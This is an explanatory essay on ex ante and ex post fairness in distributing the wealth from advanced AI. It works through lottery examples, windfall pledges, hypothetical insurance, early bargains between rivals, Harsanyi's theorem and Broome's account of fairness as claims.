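# Ex ante and ex post fairness in distributing the gains from advanced AI

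## What is shared, and the two times at which it can be judged

Ex ante and ex post fairness are two standards for judging how people share an uncertain gain. Ex ante fairness concerns the chances or expected shares people have before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post fairness concerns what they actually have afterwards. Advanced AI may create very large wealth, and nobody yet knows who will own it, so an arrangement for sharing it can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

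Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, have the same skills, savings and needs, and neither has done more than the other to deserve a fortune. Each owns one of two firms that are racing to build the most capable AI. One firm will make its owner rich, the other will end up worthless, and each has an even chance of winning. During the race, Ada and Ben have equal prospects. Afterwards, one is far richer than the other. Two people who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether this is fair, probably because one is thinking of the even odds and the other of the result.

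### The gains so far

The gains from AI take several forms and go to different people. Owners receive profits and rises in share value, which can come years before any profit. Users benefit from better and cheaper goods, and governments collect tax on some of the gains.

The largest figures to date come from share values. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* that the company was then unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million each, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Divided among everyone alive, $1 trillion comes to almost $122 each, according to ABC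 News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic was worth about $213 for each person on Earth at its first closing price.

The gains to users are harder to see because they do not appear in anyone's accounts. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the American consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning the value people get from it beyond what they pay. Its estimate was $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier, based on how much money people said they would want in exchange for giving up all such tools for a month. The average answer was far above the median, so a small number of users probably get much of the benefit. On public revenue, *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) cites a September 2026 analysis in which California's projected tax revenue over three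 budget years was $53 billion higher than the state had assumed in 2025, because of AI-driven capital gains.

Proposals for sharing AI wealth mostly concern windfalls, meaning profits so large that a firm could earn them only through an economically transformative advance in AI. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on the idea at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggested a threshold of trillions of dollars in annual profit, or more than 1% of the world's GDP. Because a windfall is measured by profit, a company that is not yet profitable has none to distribute, even if its stock is valuable.

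### Four arrangements for two people

A few terms make the case of Ada and Ben exact. A *state* is one of the ways the future may turn out, and each state has a probability. Advanced AI involves a great many states because, as *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) points out, nobody is sure when it will arrive, where, or who will create it. An *outcome* is what everybody has in one particular state. A *prospect* is what one person would get in each state, together with the probabilities. A person's *expected share* is the sum of her shares in all the states, each weighted by that state's probability. If there are two states with probabilities p and q, and Ada gets x in the first and y in the second, her expected share is px + qy. If she has an even chance of getting 100 or nothing, her expected share is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50.

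The table shows four arrangements under two equally likely states. Each row is one person's prospect. The outcome in a state is the pair of numbers for Ada and Ben in that state's column.

| Arrangement | Person | State 1 | State 2 | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Winner | Ada | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed Winner | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair Lottery | Ada | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Fair Lottery | Ben | 0 | 100 | 50 |
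| Shared Fate | Ada | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Shared Fate | Ben | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Equal Split | Ada | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal Split | Ben | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Fair Lottery is the race described above. In Fixed Winner, Ada owns both firms, so which firm wins makes no difference to Ben. In Shared Fate, Ada and Ben hold equal stakes in a single venture that makes both rich or leaves both with nothing. In Equal Split, each gets 50 whatever happens.

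The amounts are units of well-being rather than dollars. An extra dollar usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so half a fortune may well bring more than half the well-being of the whole. The example avoids this complication by stipulating that 50 is exactly half as good as 100. It also makes the strong assumption that Ada's well-being can be compared with Ben's on a single scale. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) makes the same assumption, and allows the numbers to stand for any notion of advantage, subjective or objective, that the person judging thinks relevant.

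Under both Fair Lottery and Shared Fate, Ada and Ben each have an even chance of getting 100 or nothing. Ben gets the 100 in State 2 under one arrangement and in State 1 under the other, but the states are equally likely and he has no reason to care which one makes him rich. Anyone who looks only at each person's prospects must therefore treat the two arrangements as equally good, even though Fair Lottery always leaves a gap of 100 between Ada and Ben and Shared Fate never leaves a gap.

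The reverse is true of Fixed Winner and Fair Lottery. Both always end with one person at 100 and one at 0. If it makes no moral difference who gets the 100, someone who judges only outcomes must treat the two as equally good, even though Ben has an even chance of getting it under Fair Lottery and no chance under Fixed Winner.

In an earlier paper, *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006), Fleurbaey sets out the same three arrangements for two people, Ann and Bob, and credits the comparison to the philosopher John Broome and to the economists Ben Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler. His intuition, which many readers will share, is that Fixed Winner is worse than Fair Lottery, and Fair Lottery worse than Shared Fate. Neither standard yields that ranking by itself, because equality of expected shares doesn't distinguish Fair Lottery from Shared Fate, and equality of outcomes doesn't distinguish Fixed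 Winner from Fair Lottery. Comparing expected total well-being doesn't yield it either, since the total is 100 under all four arrangements.

Equal Split and Shared Fate are equally fair ex ante and ex post, since Ada and Ben have equal expected shares and equal outcomes in every state. The two arrangements differ in risk. Ada and Ben may have views about whether to gamble together, but neither can complain of being treated worse than the other.

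The two standards differ on these four arrangements only in which ones they treat as tied. A small change makes them conflict directly. Suppose Ada gets 60 and Ben 40 in both states. The expected shares are then 60 and 40, which is less equal than the 50 and 50 of Fair Lottery, but the outcomes are more equal, with a gap of 20 instead of 100. A judge who wants equal expected shares will choose Fair Lottery, and a judge who wants equal outcomes will choose the certain split of 60 and 40.

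Two features of the example do not carry over so easily to real cases. The first is that Ada and Ben have equally good claims, so "fair" can mean "equal". Where people differ in need, effort or contribution, both standards still apply, but people dispute what counts as a fair chance or a fair result. The second is the even odds. If Ada gives her own firm a 70% chance and Ben is just as confident of his, each expects 70, and their expected shares add up to 140 when there will be only 100 to divide. Fleurbaey avoids this by using the probabilities of the person who judges the arrangement. The expected shares then add up to 100, but Ada and Ben may not agree with the expected shares that the judge assigns them.

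Mongin and Pivato (2018) define ex ante and ex post as before and after uncertainty is resolved. This is clear enough when there is only one uncertainty, but Anthropic's employees faced several. By November 2026 those who had joined early knew that they had picked a very valuable company, and Fore reports that at least 400 of them would be worth $100 million or more. On the first day of trading the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, and employees other than the founders could sell no more than a tenth of their stock that day. The uncertainty about which start-up would flourish had been resolved, but most of their wealth still depended on what AI companies will eventually earn. Anyone judging fairness ex ante or ex post therefore has to specify which uncertainty they mean.

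### Three uses of "ex ante"

Writers on AI wealth use "ex ante" to mean three different things, and readers can easily confuse an argument for one with an argument for another.

Sometimes "ex ante" refers to when a promise is made. O'Keefe calls the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI firms to give away a large part of any windfall, an "ex ante commitment", and explains that firms would sign it before any of them comes close to extreme benefits. This timing does not settle who should receive the money or in what proportions, and O'Keefe expressly leaves those questions to moral and political philosophy.

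Sometimes it refers to a judgement by expected shares, which is the ex ante sense. Bostrom and colleagues use this sense in a footnote on how an AI transition might reshuffle wealth. In one kind of reshuffle, each person's expected wealth afterwards equals her wealth now, as in a lottery where the rich hold more tickets. In another, everyone's name goes into an urn, and each person draws a name and takes over that person's wealth. The urn gives everyone the same expected share, so the poor gain in expectation at the expense of the rich. But wealth is as unequally distributed after the draw as before, because people have only exchanged positions. (If Ada and Ben draw for places in Fixed Winner, the result is Fair Lottery.) Bostrom and colleagues add that people who favour redistribution on unselfish grounds typically want less inequality, and would not be content to see a few of the poor swap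 places with the rich. Their objection is to the distribution ex post, since the urn already makes expected shares equal.

Sometimes "ex ante" refers to equal opportunity at the start. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning argue for predistribution, which means spreading skills, tools and capital before AI has made people unequal. They contrast equality of opportunity "ex-ante" with equality of outcomes "ex-post". Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) describe the two notions of fairness in the same way in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, a paper on a laboratory experiment. This description causes no problem in a simple lottery, because the only opportunity is a chance of the prize.

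In an economy, people can have equal opportunities but unequal expected shares. Ada and Ben could receive the same schooling, computing power and starting capital, and Ada's expected share could still be larger because she is more talented or works harder. If they instead drew lots for the winning firm, their expected shares would be equal, but neither would have anything to do. Equality of opportunity can also be judged after the outcome. Fleurbaey and Peragine show in *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity* that it has ex ante and ex post versions, which conflict. In the ex post version, opportunities are equal only if everyone who makes the same effort ends up with the same success, which can be checked only by looking at results.

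The Windfall Clause is a confusing case. O'Keefe considers it ex ante because firms sign early, while Huang and Manning class it with the "reactive" approaches they want to replace, because the money moves only after some firm has captured an outsized share of the economy. Both descriptions are correct, but whether the clause would make anyone's expected share fair is a separate question.

An early commitment can guarantee equal outcomes. Suppose Ada and Ben sign a contract today, before the race is decided, that requires the winner to pay the loser enough to leave them equally well off at 50 each. The contract is an ex ante commitment in O'Keefe's sense, and it turns Fair Lottery into Equal Split. Someone who cares only about ex post fairness should welcome it. But Ada and Ben could also sign a contract today that gives everything to Ada, or one that confirms that the winner keeps everything,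 and those commitments would be just as early. Equal chances do not require an early commitment. A government could wait until the race was over, tax away the winner's fortune and then raffle it among the citizens, each of whom would have the same expected share just before the draw.

An arrangement made early is more likely to be carried out. Huang and Manning fear that by the time redistribution becomes necessary, the people who control the AI economy may be powerful enough to escape meaningful taxation. If they are right, someone who wants equal outcomes has as much reason to settle the terms soon as someone who wants equal chances.

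## Agreeing on shares before the winners are known

Ada and Ben also have a selfish reason to settle the terms early. A promise to share can be good for both of them while neither knows who will win, but once the race is over, the winner only loses money by keeping it.

The moral principle behind this reasoning is the *ex ante Pareto principle*, according to which one arrangement is better than another if everyone has a better prospect under it. *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* gives a slightly stronger version, which requires only that one person's prospect be better and nobody's be worse. The principle is attractive because it seems to leave nobody with a complaint. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato also discuss an ex post version, which applies to the outcomes in each state. The ex post version cannot rank sharing against racing, because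 in each state sharing is better for the loser but worse for the winner.

To show what Ada and Ben gain by sharing, we need to treat the amounts as millions of dollars instead of well-being. We assume that the utility of an amount, meaning how good it is for the person who has it, is the square root of the number of millions. Then $100 million has a utility of 10, $50 million has a utility of about 7.07, and $25 million has a utility of 5.

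In the race, Ada and Ben each have an even chance of 100 or nothing, so each has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A certain 25 has the same utility, so each would swap that chance for any certain sum above 25. An agreement to take 50 each gives them both twice that. If they don't agree and Ada wins, her utility is 10, and giving Ben 50 would reduce it to 7.07. Her preferences haven't changed, but she no longer faces the risk that made sharing worthwhile for her.

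The race is worth 25 to each of them, or 50 in total, while the prize is 100, so their joint gain from agreeing is 50. Any division that gives each of them more than 25 is better for both than racing. Under the principle, both a split of 70 and 30 and an equal split are therefore better than the race. If they settle on 50 each, that is because their positions are alike.

The argument also works only if the risks do not strike everyone at once. In Shared Fate, Ada and Ben get rich or stay poor together, so neither can compensate the other.

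### Insurance that nobody could buy

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They imagine perfect insurance markets that open behind a veil of ignorance, before people know whether they will be innovators or workers. Everyone would insure against anything that might seriously harm them, including an invention that cuts their wages. When the invention came, the contracts would require the winners to pay the losers. Their "Observation 1" is that in such a world technological progress makes everybody better off, and everybody supports it.

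Real workers have no such contracts, so a technology that lowers their wages harms them. Economists call this kind of harm, which comes through prices, a pecuniary externality. It causes inefficiency because insurance is imperfect. A government that taxes the winners and compensates the losers brings the economy closer to what a good insurance market would have produced. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that, from an ex ante perspective, compensation is a matter of efficiency, not redistribution. They think people who oppose it in the name of free markets have taken an ex post perspective and have not understood what an ideal market would do.

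This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only that compensation interferes with markets, but it is weaker against a winner who says she never sold anyone insurance. The contract is hypothetical, and its efficiency does not show that she is bound by it.

Korinek and Stiglitz give several reasons why the insurance markets are missing. Workers would have had to buy cover long before AI was a clear possibility, and people do not live long enough for that, so their ancestors might have had to buy it for them. It is also hard to write a contract about something that nobody has invented yet. A tax has an advantage here because it can be set afterwards, when everyone can see what happened. The natural sellers of insurance are the future winners, such as entrepreneurs, who almost certainly know more about the technology than the workers who would buy from them. And an innovator who had insured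 away all her returns would have little reason to work.

The last of these is a problem for any sharing arrangement, whether by contract or tax. If Ada and Ben agree to split the prize, each may work less hard, which may shrink it. With square-root utility, they still gain as long as more than 50 of the 100 remains. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that the loss of effort would be large at the top. They see little reason to believe that Bill Gates would have invested much less had he known the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

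Buying insurance now may be too late to protect workers fully against losses from AI, because the premium rises with the probability of the loss. At fair odds, $100,000 of cover costs $1,000 if the chance of the loss is 1% and $50,000 if it is 50%, and a worker who pays $50,000 is already much poorer. On Korinek and Stiglitz's account, she suffers her first loss when the invention becomes likely enough to raise the premium. To avoid that loss, she would have needed to insure earlier against the rise in the premium. There may never have been a good time to do so, since the probability of AI may already have been above zero by the time anyone could describe it precisely enough to insure against it.

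For most people, the nearest substitute is to own shares in AI companies, which should rise in value if AI does well. But a worker who buys them now to hedge against losing her job pays a price that already reflects what investors expect AI to earn. Bostrom and colleagues add that many investors can't buy into private companies and secretive start-ups, and that by the time a new kind of asset is obviously valuable, much of its growth may be over.

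Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that without insurance bought behind the veil, redistribution is generally necessary for everyone to gain. Costless redistribution can always make progress good for everyone, but if redistribution costs too much, it may be impossible to compensate the losers, who will then have good reason to oppose the technology.

Bostrom and colleagues make a similar case without relying on ideal markets. Most actors value extra wealth less the more they have, so while the winner is unknown, an insurance-like scheme that redistributed some of the gains would improve the prospects of most of them. Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to power, suggesting that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases, so the preference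 reflects risk aversion. This is a reason to guarantee everyone some control over their own life, for instance through rights that nobody can take away or sell.

### Deals that have to come early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) challenges the common view that people should put off momentous agreements about advanced AI until they know more. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. The paper concerns deals made before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Some deals are possible only while the parties share an uncertainty, so waiting until it is resolved would rule them out.

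One kind concerns who gets the larger share. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to take nearly everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that each side values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each about 5,000. Both sides would therefore prefer almost any division to the race, even a 98% to 2% split, since the smaller share would still be about 200 units.

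People can also make agreements that depend on how much there will be to share. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if space resources go to private owners and 10 if they do not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Bob dislikes risk, while Annie is indifferent to it. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small. The agreement raises Annie's expected holding from 55 units to 66. Bob's gamble was worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and it is now worth as much as a guaranteed 35.5.

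The remaining kind depends on questions of theory. Suppose Ava would have far more use for resources if a particular moral view proved correct, while Ben would value them equally either way. Each will have 50 units, and the view has a 10% chance of being correct. Ben might agree to give Ava all 50 of his units if the view is correct, in exchange for 6 of hers if it is not. Forethought suggests that they could let an advanced AI system they both trust decide whether the view is correct.

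All these deals satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle, but they do not all make outcomes more equal. Without a deal, Annie and Bob would have had equal amounts in each state. After their deal, they have 130 and 70 in one state and 2 and 18 in the other. Ava and Ben also start out equal in both states and end up unequal in both. Insurance makes outcomes more equal when the risk is about who will win and both sides fear losing. When people trade because they differ in their attitude to risk or what they want the resources for, someone who cares about ex post equality may have to object to a deal that both of them want.

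Forethought also argues that delay reduces the expected gain from agreeing, even if nobody knows which way the odds will move. Suppose Ada and Ben wait, and news makes one of them an 80% favourite. With square-root utility, the race is then worth 64 to the favourite and 4 to the other, so the joint gain from agreeing is 100 − 68 = 32, down from 50 at even odds. News can also bring the odds closer together. If Ada starts at 80%, her chance may fall to 60% or rise to 100% with equal probability. The joint gain would then be 48 or nothing, for an average of 24, still below 32. Forethought proves that the expected gain never rises in its own model, provided both sides share the same probabilities and revise them rationally.

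The main reason for waiting is that people may not yet be wise enough to commit. Forethought worries about people who later see that their reasoning was poor even by the standards of the time. Regret alone doesn't show this, since nearly everyone who loses a bet regrets it. Someone might sell her claim to future resources because she cannot imagine wanting more than she has, and she may be unable to earn it back if AI has made her labour worthless. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen an equal number of vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with the wealth.

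Forethought proposes several safeguards. Only people who understood a deal could enter it, and a court or an AI system could void it if one party had clearly misjudged the terms given what she could have known. Some uses of the resources, such as building weapons, could be banned. And nobody could stake more than, say, 10% of her eventual claim. Deals under this cap could still provide much of the benefit. If the winner of the race gives the loser only 10 of the 100, the race becomes worth as much to each of them as a guaranteed 40, up from 25, because the first few million do the loser so much good.

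Enforcement is harder, since the winner has a strong incentive to break the agreement. A reader of Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken earlier deals. Private parties can go to court, but Forethought notes that common-law courts generally will not enforce the transfer of income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. Great powers have no higher court to enforce their deals. They might instead grow at the same pace, each retaliating against small violations, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the terms. The first option fails if one side can gain a decisive lead in secret, and nobody has tried the second. Forethought considers deals between major powers the most promising but the least tractable.

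### When one side is ahead

So far the odds have mostly been even. The table shows how the bargain changes as Ada's chance of winning rises, if both know the odds and have square-root utility.

| Ada's chance | Worth of the race to Ada | Worth of the race to Ben | Shares for Ada that both would accept | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 to 75 | 50 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 64 to 96 | 32 |
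| 95% | 90.25 | 0.25 | 90.25 to 99.75 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | none better than winning | 0 |

With an 80% chance of winning, Ada has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the race is worth a sure 64 to her. Ben's expected utility is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it is worth a sure 4 to him. Ada will refuse an equal split, because 50 is less than 64. If they instead divide the joint gain of 32 equally, she gets 80 and he gets 20, which are their expected shares in the race without the risk.

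Whether that is fair depends on how she got her 80% chance. The insurance argument takes the odds as given, so if the odds are unfair, the terms of the bargain will be too. In the last row, Ada is the Fixed Winner from the first section, and Ben has nothing to offer her.

The more the likely winner fears losing, the higher its chance of winning can be before it rejects an equal split. Ada would accept 50 only if her chance of winning were below about 71%. In Forethought's model of the United States and China, where losing is a near-total disaster, the leader would accept an equal split if its chance were no higher than about 92%. With a 99% chance, it would demand at least 91% of everything, while the other side would accept as little as about 0.01%.

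### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose that Ada and Ben are each 90% sure of winning. Each has an expected utility of 9 from the race, which makes it worth as much to them as a guaranteed 81. Together they would need 162 to give it up, but there is only 100 to share, so no split will satisfy both.

A little overconfidence doesn't prevent agreement. If each were 70% sure of winning, the race would be worth 49 to each, and both would still accept 50. But if each were 90% sure, both would prefer racing to an equal split. The ex ante Pareto principle, which had supported sharing, would then favour the race if we apply it using people's own beliefs.

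They cannot both be right. If Ada's chance really is 90%, Ben's is 10%, and the race is worth a sure 1 to him. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because people have the same preference for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to bring in so many people and goods that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The others treasure the old way of life and expect only a little extra traffic. Mongin argues that an outside body should not fund the bridge just because the citizens agree, since the only reasons they could give it contradict each other. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) has a similar case, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds rule because each camp believes it has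 more than two-thirds of the voters.

Mongin shows that such cases are very common in the standard theory of rational choice. They also underlie an impossibility result. If people differ in both their beliefs and their values, an observer who wants to be rational in the standard sense and respect every unanimous preference will generally have to adopt all of one person's beliefs or values, or contradict herself. A theorem in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the difficulty to observers with more flexible preferences.

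One response, which Mongin considers, is to respect unanimity only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values. Taken literally, this restriction excludes too much. Ada and Ben each want to be the rich one, so they never agree about which outcome is best, and even their sensible agreement at even odds would not count.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a more useful test. An agreement counts if everyone wants it and some single belief would make everyone want it. A bet on the price of oil between two people who don't mind risk fails this test, because each bets only because they think the other is wrong, and no shared belief could make both expect to gain. But the test is passed when the founder of a start-up gives an investor half the profit in return for $1 million, even though she thinks the chance of success is 90% and he thinks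 it is 30%. Because she wants to shed risk and he can bear it, both would still want the deal if they shared her estimate.

Ada and Ben's agreement to race fails the test, because each would need a better than 71% chance of winning to prefer racing to an equal split, and their chances cannot add up to more than 100%. Their agreement to share when each is 70% sure of winning passes, because even odds would justify it for both. But when each is 90% sure, they do not agree to share, so the test does not support sharing either.

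All this depends on a distinction between beliefs and tastes that some decision theorists would reject. On their view, probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of people's choices, so Ada's confidence is no more open to correction than a liking for apples. Gilboa and colleagues find this view coherent but unpersuasive. People ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other's forecasts, but they don't treat tastes this way. That seems right for a race between two firms, where at least one of the owners will turn out to be badly wrong about who would win.

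Even agreement about probabilities can mislead if people have private information. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, and neither sees the other's draw. Anyone who draws a white ball will think the other ball is probably black, and so the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. If both report this belief, a listener should conclude that both drew white, and that the number is even. Rival AI companies that know only their own results may be in a similar position, and the beliefs they share may be a poor guide to the truth.

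A simpler approach is to use the probabilities of whoever is judging the arrangement, as Fleurbaey does. A judge who thinks the odds are even will value the race at 25 for each of them and prefer an equal split, even though both reject it. This restores the case for sharing but gives up much of its original appeal, which was that everyone would agree to it.

Another difficulty arises even if everyone accepts the same odds. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* shows that a person's prospects depend on how one describes her. In its main example, a doctor has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda, and can split it or give it all to whoever arrives first. Alice and Belinda each have better prospects if the first to arrive gets the whole dose, but "the second patient to arrive" does not. Similarly, in the race, Ada and Ben both have better prospects if they share,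 but "the winner" does not.

On the paper's preferred reading, the ex ante Pareto principle favours one arrangement over another only if the first is better under every suitable description. Read this way, the principle does not favour an equal split over the race. Sharing still produces more total utility, about 14.1 against 10, so the insurance argument holds as an argument about total welfare, but it cannot show that nobody has grounds to object.

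### How much people already know

Forethought compares making deals early with choosing behind the veils of ignorance that John Harsanyi and John Rawls imagined, but describes the real veil as partial. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that some places are less likely than others to produce advanced AI.

Many people and governments are much less uncertain about who will own the gains from advanced AI than about how large those gains will be. Founders and early investors know that they own part of their companies, even though they do not know how much those companies will earn. Someone with no shares and no savings knows that she will not receive the profits, whichever company wins. Governments of countries with large AI companies can expect to tax some of the gains, while many poorer countries have no such company to tax.

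Owners have a reason to trade when they don't know how large their gains will be. A founder who fears that her company will fail can sell some of her shares for cash. But buying shares takes money, so this kind of insurance leaves out the people who have most to fear from being left behind.

Real uncertainty about who will gain from AI is greatest among parties with comparable chances, such as rival companies or, on Forethought's assumptions, the United States and China. Many well-paid workers may face it too, since they cannot tell whether AI will multiply their earnings or take their jobs. These groups could now have selfish reasons to support sharing the gains. A company's pledge to give away part of a future windfall also has a lower expected cost while the company doubts that it will win.

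People with very small chances cannot expect much from such bargaining. If Ben's chance is 1%, Ada will not accept less than 98.01, so the most he can get is just under 2. Most of the world's population is probably in a weaker position than Ben when it comes to owning AI companies. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument does apply to them, because it concerns the insurance they would have bought before anyone knew who would win. But the winners never agreed to that insurance, and some of them already have a good idea that they will win.

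## Equal chances compared with equal shares

A winner who never agreed to insure anyone may still owe the losers something out of fairness. What she owes depends partly on whether fairness requires only equal chances or also equal shares. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to imply that neither kind of equality matters in itself.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi started from expected utility theory, in which rational people rank prospects by their expected utility, as Ada and Ben did when deciding whether to race or share. Mongin and Pivato set out his three assumptions: each person follows this theory; the judge who ranks prospects on society's behalf follows it too; and the judge respects the slightly stronger version of the ex ante Pareto principle and is indifferent between two prospects if everyone else is.

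Harsanyi proved that such a judge must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

W is the social value of the prospect, U₁ to Uₙ are the expected utilities of the n people, the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive, and b is a constant that does not affect the ranking.

The case of Ada and Ben shows why. Suppose the judge thinks it equally good for either of them to get the 100. Expected utility theory requires her to value a fair coin toss for it at the average of the two outcomes, so she must think the toss exactly as good as giving the 100 to Ada. The toss gives Ada and Ben an expected utility of 50 each, so both are indifferent between it and getting 50 each for certain. By the Pareto principle, the judge must be indifferent too, so she must think 50 each exactly as good as 100 for Ada and nothing for Ben. If the coin favours Ada 70% of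 the time, the same reasoning shows that a split of 70 and 30 is equally good. The argument works for any other split of the 100, so only the total matters.

With equal weights, the judge compares expected totals, which are 100 for both Fixed Winner and Fair Lottery. If Ada's utility counts double, Fixed Winner scores 200, an arrangement in which Ben always wins scores 100, and Fair Lottery scores 150, the average of the two. An average can't be higher than both numbers that go into it, so no choice of weights can make Fair Lottery better than both alternatives.

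The economist Amartya Sen objected that these utilities may not measure well-being. They represent a person's choices among gambles, and cubing every prospect's expected utility would leave the prospects in the same order. A sum of such numbers need not be a sum of anything good. Mongin and Pivato accept the logical point, but note that the utilities might still measure well-being. For Ada and Ben, the theorem yields a sum of well-being only if we also assume that each regards an even chance of 100 as exactly as good as a certain 50. The proof also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, which rival owners may not do.

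### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued that a fair lottery between two people is better than simply picking a winner, because it gives the person who would not have been picked a "fair shake". He concluded that a judge acting for society should not have to follow expected utility theory.

The premise he attacked is *independence*. It implies that replacing one possible outcome of a lottery with an equally good one makes the lottery as a whole no better or worse. In Fixed Winner, Ada gets the 100 in both states. If Ben replaces her in State 2, the result is Fair Lottery. So if it is equally good for either of them to win, independence makes the two arrangements equally good. Under a related condition, the *sure-thing principle*, the judge ignores any state in which two arrangements have the same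 outcome. That leaves only State 2, where the judge is again indifferent between Ada and Ben winning.

Giving up independence isn't enough to avoid the result, because the result also follows from *statewise dominance*, the much weaker rule that one arrangement is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Many alternatives to expected utility theory keep this rule, and Mongin and Pivato report that decision theorists regard it as compelling.

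A judge who agrees with Diamond could instead add up the square roots of people's expected shares. Fixed Winner then scores √100 + √0 = 10, and Fair Lottery scores √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. This method respects the ex ante Pareto principle, since a higher expected share always raises the score. But it violates expected utility theory at the level of society, because a toss between two arrangements that each score 10 scores more than 10. In *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022) divide the responses to Harsanyi into those that drop expected utility to account for ex ante equity and those that drop the Pareto principle to account for ex post equity.

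Harsanyi first replied that a judge acting for society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, since Diamond's example is a test of whether those standards include expected utility theory. Harsanyi also argued that Fixed Winner looks unfair only because we ignore the chances people had earlier. In his view, Ben did have a chance, because he might have turned out to be Ada in a "great lottery of life".

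The second reply seems to prove too much, because it would make every inequality of birth the result of a fair draw. It also treats a chance of being someone else as equivalent to a chance of getting something oneself. Ben can lose a coin toss, but it is hard to see how he could have lost a draw held before he existed. The economist Simon Grant and colleagues have argued that the two kinds of chance need not obey the same rules.

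The philosopher John Broome instead describes the outcomes more fully. "Ada wins after a fair draw" may be a different outcome from "Ada wins because nobody gave Ben a chance". If being denied a chance itself harms Ben by, say, 5 units, then Fixed Winner totals 95 and Fair Lottery totals 100. Diamond's preference for the lottery is then consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. However, this approach requires an explanation of what the unfairness consists in and how much it matters.

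### Claims that a lottery can satisfy

Broome explains fairness in terms of claims. A person has a claim to a good if there is a reason to give it to her that is owed to her in particular, such as a need or a promise. Fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If Ada and Ben have equal claims to some grain, each should get half. If Ada's claim is three times as strong as Ben's, she should get three quarters.

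Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. As *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, Broome thinks people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, "however large or small the amount may be". Throwing the grain away would therefore be perfectly fair. Broome can still object to the waste, but only for reasons other than fairness.

Some goods, such as a kidney for transplant, are useless if divided. Broome suggests that a lottery can then partly make up for this by giving each person a substitute for the good, which is a chance of getting it in proportion to her claim. The substitute is imperfect, because only one person gets the kidney, but it is fairer than giving someone the kidney without a draw. This account ranks three of the arrangements in the running example in the order many people find intuitive. Shared Fate comes first because it always treats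 Ada and Ben equally, Fair Lottery comes second because it gives them equal substitutes, and Fixed Winner comes last because it gives Ben neither the good nor a substitute.

Unequal claims are harder to handle. If Ada needs the kidney twice as much as Ben, Broome's weighted lottery gives her a two-in-three chance of getting it. Some people would give it to her without a lottery, and those who favour a lottery may be unable to tell reliably whether her claim is two or three times as strong as Ben's.

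Money can be divided, so on Broome's account a lottery for money is usually a poor substitute for dividing it. Suppose a company had to give away $1 trillion and everyone alive had an equal claim to it. It could give everyone about $122, or it could raffle a million prizes of $1 million, giving each person about one chance in 8,200. Both schemes offer each person the same expected amount of money, but only the first satisfies everyone's claim. The raffle would be easier to defend if small sums did no good, for instance if everyone needed a treatment that cost $1 million.

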